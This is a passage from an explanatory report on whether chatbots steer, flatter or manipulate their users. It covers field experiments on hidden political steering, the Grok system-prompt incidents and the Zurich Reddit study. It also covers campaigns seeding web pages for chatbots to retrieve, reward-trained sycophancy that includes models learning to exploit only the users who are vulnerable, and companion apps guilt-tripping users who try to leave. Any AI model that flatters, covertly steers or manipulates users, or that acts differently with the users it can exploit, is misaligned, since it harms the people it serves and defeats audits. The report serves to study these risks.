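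An AI company would not have to buy its users' attention, as a campaign does, to get them to receive a message. It already has millions of conversations a day, but few of them are about the subject it wants to influence. The field experiment is therefore a better guide to what a company could do, while the cost estimates are more useful for judging campaigns.

### The case that mass persuasion is hard

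Before anyone ran the field experiment, many researchers expected AI to have modest political effects. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a long review of the evidence, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that a new message has to compete with existing influences on how people vote. Party loyalty often forms early in life and shapes how people interpret what they hear later. Social groups, income and personal experience also affect their votes.

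Field experiments on campaigns support this view. In 2017, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections and found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. Their nine new experiments also averaged zero. Another team removed political advertisements from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout, polarisation or opinions of the candidates.

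Commercial advertising has weak effects too. According to a review that Simon and Altay cite, spending 1% more on advertising typically raises sales by only about 0.1%.

In *Generative AI and elections*, a shorter version of their argument, Simon and Altay stress that misleading content has no effect unless people pay attention to it. The internet already contains more of it than people want, and those who read a lot of it tend to seek it out, so producing more would change little. They also think personalised messages have little advantage over generic ones, which fits the results of the largest experiments on open persuasion.

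*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a political science preprint, reaches a similar conclusion. It predicts that most people will still see little political news and that public opinion will remain hard to change for long. But it makes an exception for governments that control AI development, because they could build their preferred version of events into the technology. Such a government could slant answers about history, economics and foreign news all at once, and its citizens might have few other sources to check them against. A field experiment on one policy in the United States reveals little about that situation.

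Parts of this case apply better to advertisements and fake news than to chatbots, since people who ask a chatbot a question want the answer. The campaign experiments also concern general elections, where most people already know which candidate they prefer.

Simon and Altay also point out that AI did not have the large effects on the 2024 elections that many people had predicted. This is good evidence against a dramatic effect but weaker evidence against a small hidden one, because nobody could tell from election results whether a chatbot had moved half a percent of voters.

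### When one point is enough

A small average effect can still decide a close election. If 300,000 of the million voters in a referendum use the same slanted chatbot, and it persuades 1 in 100 of them to vote yes instead of no, the yes side gains 3,000 votes and the no side loses 3,000. That changes the gap between them by 6,000 votes, or 0.6% of the total, which would reverse a very close result. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

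The 1 in 100 estimate comes from the field experiment's imaginary referendum, and the true figure could be zero or nearly 4 in 100. It also averages together people whom the chatbot steered in opposite directions. A company would push everyone the same way and could gain votes only from people not already on its side.

In an election as close as Florida's, almost any influence could be decisive, including one newspaper's endorsement or a long queue at a polling station. A slanted chatbot might also tip such an election, but that would not mean it controls how people vote. A company would also find this hard to plan, because it would risk exposure for months and few elections would turn out to be close enough for the effort to matter.

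The popular claim is only that chatbots influence large numbers of people, so it could be true even if no election result changed. If a chatbot with 100 million users steered them as the experimental one did, a shift of one percentage point would mean a million changed opinions. Whether that supports the claim depends on what "large numbers" means, because a million is a lot of people, but 99 out of 100 users would keep their opinion.

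### What a more determined company could do

The field experiment may understate how strong hidden steering could be, because the researchers changed only the system prompt and told the chatbot to be restrained. A company could also use post-training, which made models up to 51% more persuasive in the experiments on open argument. If post-training strengthened passing remarks by the same proportion, which nobody has tested, the effect would rise from 0.034 to about 0.05 SD. That is still small, but a company might find methods better suited to brief remarks.

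A company could also tell the chatbot to argue more often or at greater length, but users would be more likely to notice and might like the answers less. Velez and colleagues took 437 opening messages from real conversations and generated new replies using the instructions for open persuasion. They then scored the old and new replies with a model that predicts which answers people prefer. The original, gently slanted replies scored 0.41 SD higher than the openly persuasive ones.

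A chatbot could also be made to slant its answers on many subjects towards one party or ideology. This would create far more opportunities to influence users than slanting answers about a single policy, and people might not connect a remark about taxes with one about policing. It would also give auditors many more chances to detect a pattern. The experiment tested only one issue, so the combined effect of a broad slant is unknown. The researchers expect smaller effects on issues where people already have firm views.

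Steering might become more effective as people grow familiar with a chatbot. Many people have used the same one for years, and it may remember their jobs, families and worries. Velez and colleagues suggest that this could increase trust and therefore persuasion, citing, among other works, *Tailored to you*, a 2026 study by Canfer Akbulut and others of the long-term effects of personalised language models. In the field experiment, steering moved people who trusted the service by 0.060 SD and those who didn't by 0.021 SD, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Participants had used the service for only 12 weeks by the end. They also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive information, which could have made them more careful than ordinary users.

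Other features of the experiment probably made steering look stronger than it would be in ordinary life. The researchers paid people to use the chatbot, promoted economic subjects to them and chose an issue on which opinions move easily. It is hard to say whether the overall result is too high or too low.

Political use of chatbots is also growing. In the weeks before the 2024 US election, election-related activity made up just over 1% of the use of Anthropic's products, according to a summary of Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024*. The figure of more than 5% on Election Day in 2026 covers one day and only the consumer service, so comparing the two doesn't give an exact measure of growth. But more people used Claude during the 2026 midterms than during any earlier US election. The share of US voters who looked for political information online rose from 4% in 1996 to 29% in 2004. If chatbots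 follow the same path, the lack of openings for steering, which protected people in the field experiment, will offer less protection.

### Why books were easier than policies

Hidden promotion added 21 to 41 sponsored choices per 100 eBook shoppers, while hidden arguments about basic income gained about one vote per 100 people. Researchers measured these effects differently, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the gap is still large enough to matter.

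The eBook shoppers had asked for help, so the chatbot's whole answer could be a sales pitch, and they mostly had weak preferences. They also chose straight away, before the pitch's effect could fade or a friend could recommend something else. In the field experiment, the chatbot could only add a sentence or two to an answer about something else, and nearly everyone who used it already had a view on basic income and was given arguments against that view.

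The social media test by Velez and colleagues falls between these extremes, because paying people to discuss the subject guaranteed that it came up. The immediate effect was about five times as large as the effect of eight weeks of steering on basic income. But nine weeks after the researchers removed the hidden instructions, the effect had fallen to 0.03 SD and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

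It matters much less that persuasion fades when a company wants to sell something, because the effect only has to last until the customer buys, whereas a political opinion has to last until polling day. Hidden advertising can therefore add up across millions of purchases even if it changes each customer's mind for only a few minutes. It would probably also have more opportunities than political persuasion, because political conversations with Claude ended in advice or a recommendation much less often than conversations on other subjects.

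Voting for a local court or school board can be more like choosing a book than choosing a president, because few people know much about the candidates. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude for help weighing their options or deciding how to vote in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that David Rand, who has led much of the research on AI persuasion, uploaded an hour-long video of a school board forum, asked an AI which candidates best matched his values and used the answer to make his choices. Friends who knew more about local politics agreed with his reasoning, but Rand warned that AI tends to mirror its users' biases.

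In such a contest, the voter raises the subject, has barely formed an opinion and may vote the same day. Suppose 5,000 people vote for a school board and 15% of them ask the same chatbot for advice. If a hidden slant moved one in ten of those 750 people from the leading candidate to the favoured one, the 75 switched votes would overturn a lead of up to 149. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, because no experiment has tested hidden steering on voters who ask for help with a real local ballot.

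## Recorded cases of chatbots steering their users

In the experiments, researchers gave the chatbot its hidden aim. Testing the agency premise means asking whether anyone has done the same outside a study, or whether training has had a similar effect by accident. There are documented cases of both, but in most of them the steering was either easy to see or had no measured effect on users.

### An instruction inside xAI

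At about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, Elon Musk's social network. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a reply to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. Grok gave the statistics and then discussed attacks on white farmers. Velez and colleagues mention another case, in which the user had asked about sinus treatments.

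xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said that whoever made the change had got around its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It promised extra checks and a round-the-clock monitoring team, and IT-Online reports that it also began publishing Grok's system prompts. But xAI did not say who was responsible or exactly how they had changed the chatbot, as *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out.

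SpaceDaily reports that Musk had previously accused South African politicians of "openly pushing for genocide of white people". That gives critics a reason to doubt that the employee acted alone, but no public evidence shows that Musk or anyone else ordered the change. The agency premise holds either way, because someone at the company told the chatbot to push a political claim on the public.

Users couldn't see the instruction given to Grok, but its effects were hard to miss, so the steering was not secret. If Grok had slanted its answers only when people asked about South Africa, the change might have lasted much longer. Nobody measured whether the episode changed anyone's opinion.

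Grok told one user that its creators had instructed it to address the subject. This resembles ChatGPT's confession to Eugene Torres, except that xAI confirmed there had been an instruction. xAI did not confirm the wording Grok gave for it.

An incident three months earlier came closer to covert influence. In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt contained instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. They learned this from text that Grok displayed while working out an answer. The answers alone would have revealed little, because readers can't see which sources a chatbot has left out. xAI blamed that incident on an unauthorised change too (The Decoder, 2025).

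In July 2025, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on divisive subjects. xAI explained that the model had no opinion of its own but identified xAI as its maker, so it looked up what the company or Musk might have said. If that is right, a chatbot can start to favour its owner's views without being told to. Publishing system prompts would not reveal this kind of slant, and outsiders also have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use.

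### Researchers posing as Reddit users

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than a thousand AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They used dozens of accounts and reviewed the comments before posting them (Willison, 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*). Some comments were written as if by a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (404 Media, *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*).

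This influence was covert, and it met the working definition of manipulation because the false identities gave readers a reason to believe claims about personal experience. The researchers had also falsely told the AI models that the Reddit users had given informed consent.

The experiment became known because the researchers told the forum's moderators about it afterwards. The moderators informed the forum's members and complained to the university, whose ethics committee had approved the study. *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) contrasts the study with work by OpenAI, which had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without experimenting on unwitting people. Reddit's chief legal officer called the study "improper and highly unethical". The researchers decided not to publish it.

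The draft included a measure of the effect, which is unusual for a real case. Forum members award a symbol called a delta to comments that change their view. The AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments, according to iAfrica. The draft reported a success rate of 9% to 18% for the AI comments, compared with about 3% for people.

Those figures are hard to generalise. People who post on this forum ask others to change their minds, and they may award a delta for a good point that shifts their view only slightly. The researchers also did not randomly assign posts to a human or an AI, so the AI may have replied earlier or to easier posts.

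According to the draft, users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. But the forum discourages members from accusing each other of arguing in bad faith, so some may have kept their suspicions to themselves. The study still shows that a few people could post undisclosed AI comments in a busy forum for four months without being stopped. The people who read these comments thought they were talking to other people, so the study doesn't show that a chatbot misled its own users.

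### Writing for chatbots instead of voters

Outsiders may be able to influence a chatbot's answers by changing the web pages it reads, without access to the company that runs it. When someone asks about current events, many chatbots search the web, add passages from the pages they find to the prompt, and generate an answer from that text.

Dustin Lloyd, who was seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Missouri's state legislature, tried to change what chatbots said about him by adding a page of questions and answers to his campaign website. *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026), a New York Times story carried by The Straits Times, reports that a chatbot had recommended his opponent, citing her focus on small businesses, but recommended Lloyd after his changes. Chatbots can answer the same question differently from one day to the next, so a proper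 test would ask it many times before and after the change. But the page plausibly made the difference, because the chatbot had previously missed Lloyd's support for small businesses.

A new industry sells ways to influence chatbots' answers, under names such as answer engine optimisation. One company, Caucus AI, found that text newly added to Wikipedia appeared in a chatbot's answers about 12 minutes later. Three chatbots also repeated the slogan of Mary Peltola, a candidate for the US Senate in Alaska. The company says it doesn't know why chatbots repeat some messages and not others.

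A pitch that a consulting firm prepared for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts, went beyond the ordinary campaign work of correcting a thin web page about a candidate. According to *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, an October 2026 Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, the firm proposed hundreds of policy pages written for chatbots, content on Reddit and YouTube, and paid placements on websites that chatbots already cite. The firm would then track the chatbots' answers and keep changing the content until the answers reflected Minogue's platform.

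A voter who asked about housing policy might then read an answer based partly on text the campaign had paid for but credited to a seemingly independent website. This resembles the sponsored kettle, except that the chatbot's operator wouldn't know about the sponsor either. Reuters learned of the plan from a document that shows what the firm proposed but not what the campaign did. The campaign did not respond to requests for comment, and no study has measured the effect of such work on votes.

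Chatbots have also spread foreign propaganda. On 20 October 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Researchers connected it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group. By the next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Few reliable sources had written about the video by then, so the chatbots had little to check it against.

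NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, found the problem by questioning the chatbots. It is unclear whether the group was targeting chatbots or benefited by chance when they repeated its story. The video had more than 850,000 views in its first day on X, but nobody knows how many people heard the accusation from a chatbot.

Chatbots give many wrong answers that nobody planted. Before Scotland's parliamentary election in May 2026, the British think tank Demos found that more than a third of AI-generated answers about the vote were inaccurate. Some chatbots invented candidates and financial scandals. A candidate who found a false scandal in an answer could easily suspect a rival of planting it, even though the chatbot might have made it up.

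### Advertising around the answer

Advertising is the most common way for an outsider to pay for a chatbot user's attention. The table is based on company documents that Qiu and Mei (2026) collected in May 2026 for *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*.

| Service | What the company says |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads appear below answers for some users and do not influence the answers |
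| Microsoft Copilot | Ads appear below answers, with an introduction explaining their link to the conversation |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads appear above, below and in some countries within the AI summary |
| Meta AI | Chats may help to choose ads on Meta's other services; the company discloses no paid placement in chats |
| Perplexity | Users can buy products, but advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
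| Claude | No ads, and advertisers have no influence on answers |

Advertising has spread quickly since then. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026. By October, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Sood (2026), in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*, reports that Google is bringing ads in AI Mode, its conversational search service, to ten more countries and to follow-up questions in the US, and that it promises to label them clearly. Google is also preparing to put ads in Gemini's chats, according to Dergarabedian (2026), in *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats*.

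OpenAI says in *Ads in ChatGPT* that ads run on separate systems from the model and that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" its answers. The company doesn't accept political ads or place ads near conversations about health or politics. Advertisers don't see people's chats, but OpenAI uses the current conversation to help choose which ads appear and, if personalisation is turned on, can also use past chats and saved memories.

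A user may find this intrusive, but it differs from hidden steering because the label shows who is paying. The eBook experiment suggests that the difference matters, because shoppers chose sponsored books far more often when the chatbot promoted them in its own words than when it only listed one first.

Qiu and Mei found no public documentation of any major service that sells space inside the wording of its answers. Academic researchers have designed ways of doing it, including auctions in which advertisers bid to influence each word a model generates. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the difference between two probabilities:

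P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

The first term is the probability that a chatbot recommends product x, or that the user selects it, with a commercial intervention π. The second is the same probability without any intervention, with the user's preferences, u, and the conversation, c, unchanged. In the eBook experiment, the chatbot's unlabelled promotion made a difference of about 41 percentage points for sponsored books as a group.

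Outsiders can't directly observe how ChatGPT would answer without its advertising system, since only OpenAI can switch that system off. They could approximate the comparison by asking the same shopping questions from accounts that show ads and from paid accounts that don't, then checking whether the answers from accounts with ads favour current advertisers. Any difference might instead arise because the two kinds of account use different models. Until someone runs such tests regularly, the evidence that answers are independent of advertising consists mainly of the companies' own assurances.

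Answers and ads may also become harder to tell apart. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes a test of "Sponsored Agents", chatbots that people can talk to after clicking an ad. These are open about their sponsor, like the tram campaign's chatbot, but they can tailor a sales pitch to each customer, as the promoting bookseller did. In the eBook experiment, labels and a warning reduced the effect of such a pitch only slightly, if at all.

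### How approval turns into flattery

Advertisers and campaigns want something from users. Training can bias a chatbot even when nobody does. A common method works as follows:

1. The model writes two answers to the same message.
2. A person chooses the better one. Some companies also record whether users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.
3. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices and give each answer a score.
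4. They adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely, and repeat the process many times.

People's slight preference for flattery can become a chatbot's strong habit in the last step. Suppose people prefer the more flattering of two equally accurate answers 55% of the time. The difference between two answers' scores in a reward model is usually the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other, so the flattering answer scores higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

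Engineers usually add a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its earlier behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result of training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by e^(0.2/β). With β set at 0.1, the odds rise about sevenfold, so a chatbot that used to flatter people half the time would do so 88% of the time. This happens even though nobody in this example asked for flattery and most of the individual choices were close to 50/50.

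In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one, and that reward models sometimes scored such answers higher than correct ones.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users soon posted screenshots of the model praising absurd business plans and applauding people for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which had probably weakened another reward that had been limiting flattery.

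None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and users who tried the update seemed to like it, so the company went ahead. This poor judgement explains the flattery without assuming a plan to manipulate anyone. Users exposed the problem quickly because the praise was so excessive, and a milder version might have gone unnoticed for months.

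Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on user feedback can teach language models to behave harmfully. They trained small models to please simulated users in settings such as therapy and political questions. In one conversation, a model encouraged a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through a working week. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful behaviour, the model learned to recognise those users and behaved normally with nearly everyone else.

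An audit that tests a chatbot with typical users could therefore miss the problem altogether. Some of the researchers' attempts to filter out manipulative answers during training also left subtler ones behind. But the users in the study were language models playing roles, and real people may reward different answers.

### Sycophancy in 2026

Myra Cheng and colleagues published a larger set of tests in the journal Science in March 2026. The 11 models tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, including in cases of deception or illegal acts. In experiments with about 2,400 people, talking with a sycophantic chatbot made participants more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more eager to use it again.

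A company that trains its chatbot on what users like would therefore have to counteract their feedback to avoid sycophancy. The result is also some of the best evidence that chatbots influence people without anyone intending it. But the study measured how people judged themselves and their quarrels, and what they said they would do about those quarrels. Nobody has shown that they went on to treat a friend or partner worse.

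In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues published an analysis of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They used AI models to look for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. About 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example when the chatbot confirmed a far-fetched theory. Users tended to rate conversations with potential for distortion more favourably than other conversations.

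The figure of 1 in 1,300 describes risk, because the researchers usually couldn't see what happened to the person afterwards, and it comes from one company's product. At that rate, a service with tens of millions of daily conversations would still have many thousands of such conversations a day.

### Goodbyes on companion apps

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners, and their makers earn more when people stay. In 2025, Julian De Freitas, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp studied what happens when users try to leave. They had a language model play the user, chat for a while and say goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps.

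On five of the apps, the chatbot responded with an emotionally manipulative message 37% of the time on average, ranging from about 14% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. In some messages, the chatbot made the user feel guilty for leaving or complained of neglect. In others, it mentioned something the user would miss, such as a secret or a photo. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for mental wellbeing, never sent manipulative messages, so a company can evidently build a companion app without them.

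The researchers then tested such replies on about 3,300 US adults. After saying goodbye, people who got the most effective replies sent up to 14 times as many messages as those who got a neutral one. People rarely write much after saying goodbye, so 14 times as many can still mean only a few extra messages. Many kept writing because they were curious or wanted to object, and the pushier replies made people more likely to say they would stop using the app.

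The user reads every word of the guilt trip, though the commercial reason for it may be less obvious. It isn't clear who is responsible. A company might have written the tactic into its system prompt or rewarded the model for long conversations, or the model might have imitated clingy characters in fiction. Companies could settle the question by publishing their instructions and training goals. The tactic makes people stay longer but doesn't push them towards a particular product or opinion.

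### What doctors know about delusions

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite strong evidence against it. It is a common symptom of psychosis, a state in which people lose touch with reality. In 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned that chatbots might fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis. Most of the early evidence came from news reports such as the one about Torres, but doctors have since added case reports and rough estimates of how often such cases occur.

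In 2025, Joseph Pierre and colleagues in San Francisco described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot at first said it could not be him, but later told her she was not crazy. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication and became ill again three months later.

The doctors had the chat logs, so they could see that the chatbot had encouraged her belief. They could not tell whether she would have become ill without the chatbot. She had slept very little and was taking prescribed stimulants, and both can contribute to psychosis. Before her relapse, she had stopped taking the antipsychotic and had again slept too little.

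In a 2026 study, Jared Moore and colleagues analysed more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. They found that 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking and that the chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. The researchers chose these people because they reported harm, so the study can't show how often similar conversations end well.

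Danish psychiatric records give some idea of how common the problem is. Østergaard and his colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients and found 38 whose use of chatbots might have harmed their mental health, most often by worsening delusions. The figure covers only people who were already patients, and it is probably an undercount because staff had no routine reason to ask about chatbots.

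In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which would be about 560,000 of its roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. Schizophrenia alone affects about 1 in 300 people worldwide, or 0.33%, so many users would show signs of psychosis in any week even if chatbots were harmless. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are rare and difficult to detect and measure.

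Neither source reports how many people became ill because of a chatbot. Long, sleepless conversations may bring on psychosis, but they can also be an early sign of it. Someone who is becoming manic may talk to a chatbot all night because their friends are asleep. Chatbots may also give a delusion its subject without causing the illness, as radio and television have.

Researchers could get better evidence by comparing people who have just had their first episode of psychosis with similar people who have not. They would need dated chat logs to see whether heavy use began before the first symptoms. They could also check whether first episodes have become more common since chatbots spread, though a small rise would be hard to distinguish from the effects of changes in drug use or diagnosis. The case reports make it likely that chatbots can worsen some people's delusions, but it is unknown whether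 they cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

### Serious harm without a plan

Surveys can miss serious harm that affects only a tiny share of users. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users. If it seriously worsened the delusions of 1 in 100,000 of them, a hypothetical rate, 12,000 people would be affected. A poll of 1,000 users would most likely include none of them, and average opinion on any subject would stay the same.

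A lack of intent wouldn't excuse the company either. A carmaker has to recall cars once it knows their brakes fail, even if it never intended the fault. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a new model, GPT-5, but so many users missed the old one that the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI already knew that GPT-4o tended to flatter users, so from then on some of its responsibility came from the decision to bring the model back, even though the original fault had been an accident.

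The variety of the delusions is also evidence against a plan to change what people think. Anthony Duncan came to believe he was a federal agent, Torres that he could escape a simulated world, and the woman in San Francisco that she was communicating with her dead brother. Someone who wanted to sell a product or win an election would gain nothing from convincing people of such different things. A chatbot that agrees with whatever each user says would produce this variety.

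## What suspicion and warnings do to people's judgement

People who think a chatbot is trying to manipulate them tend to believe less of what it tells them, whether or not they are right about its aims. This protects them if the chatbot is misleading them, but it can also lead them to reject accurate information.

### Suspicion of an accurate chatbot

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested how suspicion affects persuasion when a chatbot argues for the view most experts hold. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a US citizen. Over three rounds of conversation, ChatGPT tried to talk each person out of one of these beliefs. The researchers instructed it to be persuasive but not to make up evidence.

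Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants read nothing. Another quarter read a neutral notice that AI can be biased despite its designers' efforts. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed towards the opposing party's views. The rest read the same text plus facts about the politics of Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, and saw a photo of him with a politician from the opposing party, either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

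| Message before the conversation | Average fall in the false belief (0 to 4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Bias against the reader's party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with facts about Altman and a photo | 0.86 | 28% |

The margin of error around the 28% runs from 16% to 40%, so the photo and extra facts may have added nothing. The neutral notice made no detectable difference. Without any message, 34.4% of participants gave up their belief completely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest message. Suspicion therefore led about 12 in every 100 people to keep a belief they would otherwise have dropped. Some of the six beliefs are more debatable than others ("trade deficits are bad" is partly a value judgement), but the chatbot always argued for the view most economists hold.

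The suspicious participants wrote more and argued more than the others. Afterwards, they were 0.20 SD less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again.

Everything in the warnings was true, but Republicans read only about left-wing influences on ChatGPT and Democrats only about right-wing ones. The warnings were therefore a mild case of paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Their effect did not differ clearly between the parties. Politicians could use the same tactic to protect a false belief among their supporters without having to defend it, by convincing them that the chatbot is biased towards the other side.

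### Warnings about one-sided arguments

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning for people using chatbots that argued one side of a political question. The warning said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, may have "motives beyond just providing accurate information" and can be prompted to persuade or manipulate. They ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans, one about building denser housing and the other about 15 political questions, such as whether more emphasis on traditional family ties would solve many of the country's problems.

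Without the warning, participants' answers moved about 8 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's side. The warning reduced this movement by 48% (margin of error 37% to 60%). The pooled reduction was only about 2 points. Telling people which side the chatbot would take had no detectable additional effect, so a warning may not need to identify the chatbot's aim. But some participants may have resisted the chatbot because they guessed the researchers expected them to.

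The warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI overall, which fell by less than 1 point out of 100. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protected people specifically against political persuasion. But they did not test whether people who had read it still accepted accurate corrections, and the trust result is a poor substitute for that test. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the strongest message lowered trust in chatbots by only 0.10 SD but reduced the correction of false beliefs by more than a quarter.

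It is unclear why this general warning worked when the neutral notice about bias did not. The warning may have worked because it mentioned a motive. People often resist when they realise that someone wants to persuade them, whereas "AI can be biased" may sound like a routine disclaimer. The topics also differed, and a mild notice may matter less when the evidence is mostly on one side.

Warnings don't always work. In another experiment, people wrote about social issues with an AI tool that suggested slanted ways to finish their sentences, and their opinions shifted towards the slant. The researchers warned people before or after the task, but "nothing helped", team member Mor Naaman told Scientific American. Suggested phrases may be harder to resist than a chatbot's arguments, which people can dispute, because the phrases they accept become part of their own text.

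### Distrust and discernment

A good warning would improve discernment, the ability to resist misleading influence while still accepting sound information. General distrust makes people accept less information, whether it is sound or misleading.

A warning can easily make people more distrustful without making them better at telling real news from fake. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) found this in a study of 897 Canadians. Some participants watched a two-minute video showing how AI tools can produce a fake news story and a realistic picture to go with it, and most of those who watched said it scared them. Participants then judged whether the events in eight news items, four genuine and four AI-generated fakes, had really happened.

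People who watched the video had 16% higher odds of calling an item fake than a group that saw no video. The increase was about as large for genuine news as for fakes, and viewers became no better at telling them apart. All the groups did only slightly better than chance. The video gave no tips on spotting fakes, so viewers had little to guide them except a general sense of danger.

General distrust can lead people to reject sound advice. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about their medicines. It gives 900 of them sound advice and 100 misleading advice, and 60% of each group believe it. One warning halves the number of believers in both groups. A better warning halves the number who believe the misleading advice but lowers the number who believe the sound advice by only a twentieth.

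| | Believe sound advice (out of 900) | Believe misleading advice (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 540 | 60 |
| Warning that causes general distrust | 270 | 30 |
| Warning that improves discernment | 513 | 30 |

Both warnings save 30 people from being misled, so researchers who tested only misleading advice would report that each cut persuasion by 50%. But the warning that causes general distrust also leads 270 people to reject sound advice, compared with 27 for the better warning. Orchinik and Rand tested only one-sided persuasion, and DiGiuseppe and Robison tested only accurate correction, so neither experiment shows whether its warning caused general distrust.

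The right amount of suspicion depends on how often chatbots mislead people. If half of the advice in the example were misleading, general distrust would prevent 150 errors and cause 150. A person who overestimates how often chatbots manipulate people will therefore reject too much good information. The right amount also depends on how serious the errors are, because one person believing dangerous advice about an overdose may be worse than many people ignoring a useful tip.

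### Alerts and training

A warning at the start of a conversation can't identify which replies to doubt. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tried to solve this with an animated dog that sat beside the chat and barked when a separate AI model detected manipulation. Each alert named the suspected tactic and asked the person to think again. The alerts reduced the share of steered suggestions that people followed by about 18 percentage points. Briefing people on manipulative tactics beforehand reduced it by about 12 points, but that drop could be due to chance. Making people type a response to each alert worked no better than letting them dismiss it.

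One choice in the experiment had a fairly clear better answer. The chatbot warmly praised a Paris hotel that had lower ratings and cost more than another, which it described in a single flat sentence. Half of the people who got neither alerts nor a briefing chose the praised hotel, compared with 13% of those who got alerts they could dismiss.

The warning system also flagged innocent replies. People who could dismiss its alerts received about 13 on average, including about four when the chatbot had not been told to manipulate them. The 18-point drop was measured only for manipulative suggestions, so it doesn't show whether false alarms put people off good ones. People also tend to ignore warnings they see repeatedly, so the benefit might shrink over months of use.

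Training may help people judge individual answers better. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which found that teaching people about manipulative tactics in advance improved discernment without making them distrust everything. Most of that evidence comes from static material such as social media posts, not conversations. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. This made them less susceptible to persuasion by AI and did not measurably change their trust in it. Their self-reported AI literacy also improved, but that did not explain the result, so it isn't clear what the exercise taught them.

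People also need to know what to do with a warning. The health study *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that messages about the risks of language models changed how much people trusted the models, but only those who already had accurate knowledge of AI became more confident about deciding when to rely on them. For other people, an instruction such as "check this dose with a pharmacist" may be more useful than a reminder that chatbots make mistakes.

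### What exaggerated fear can cost

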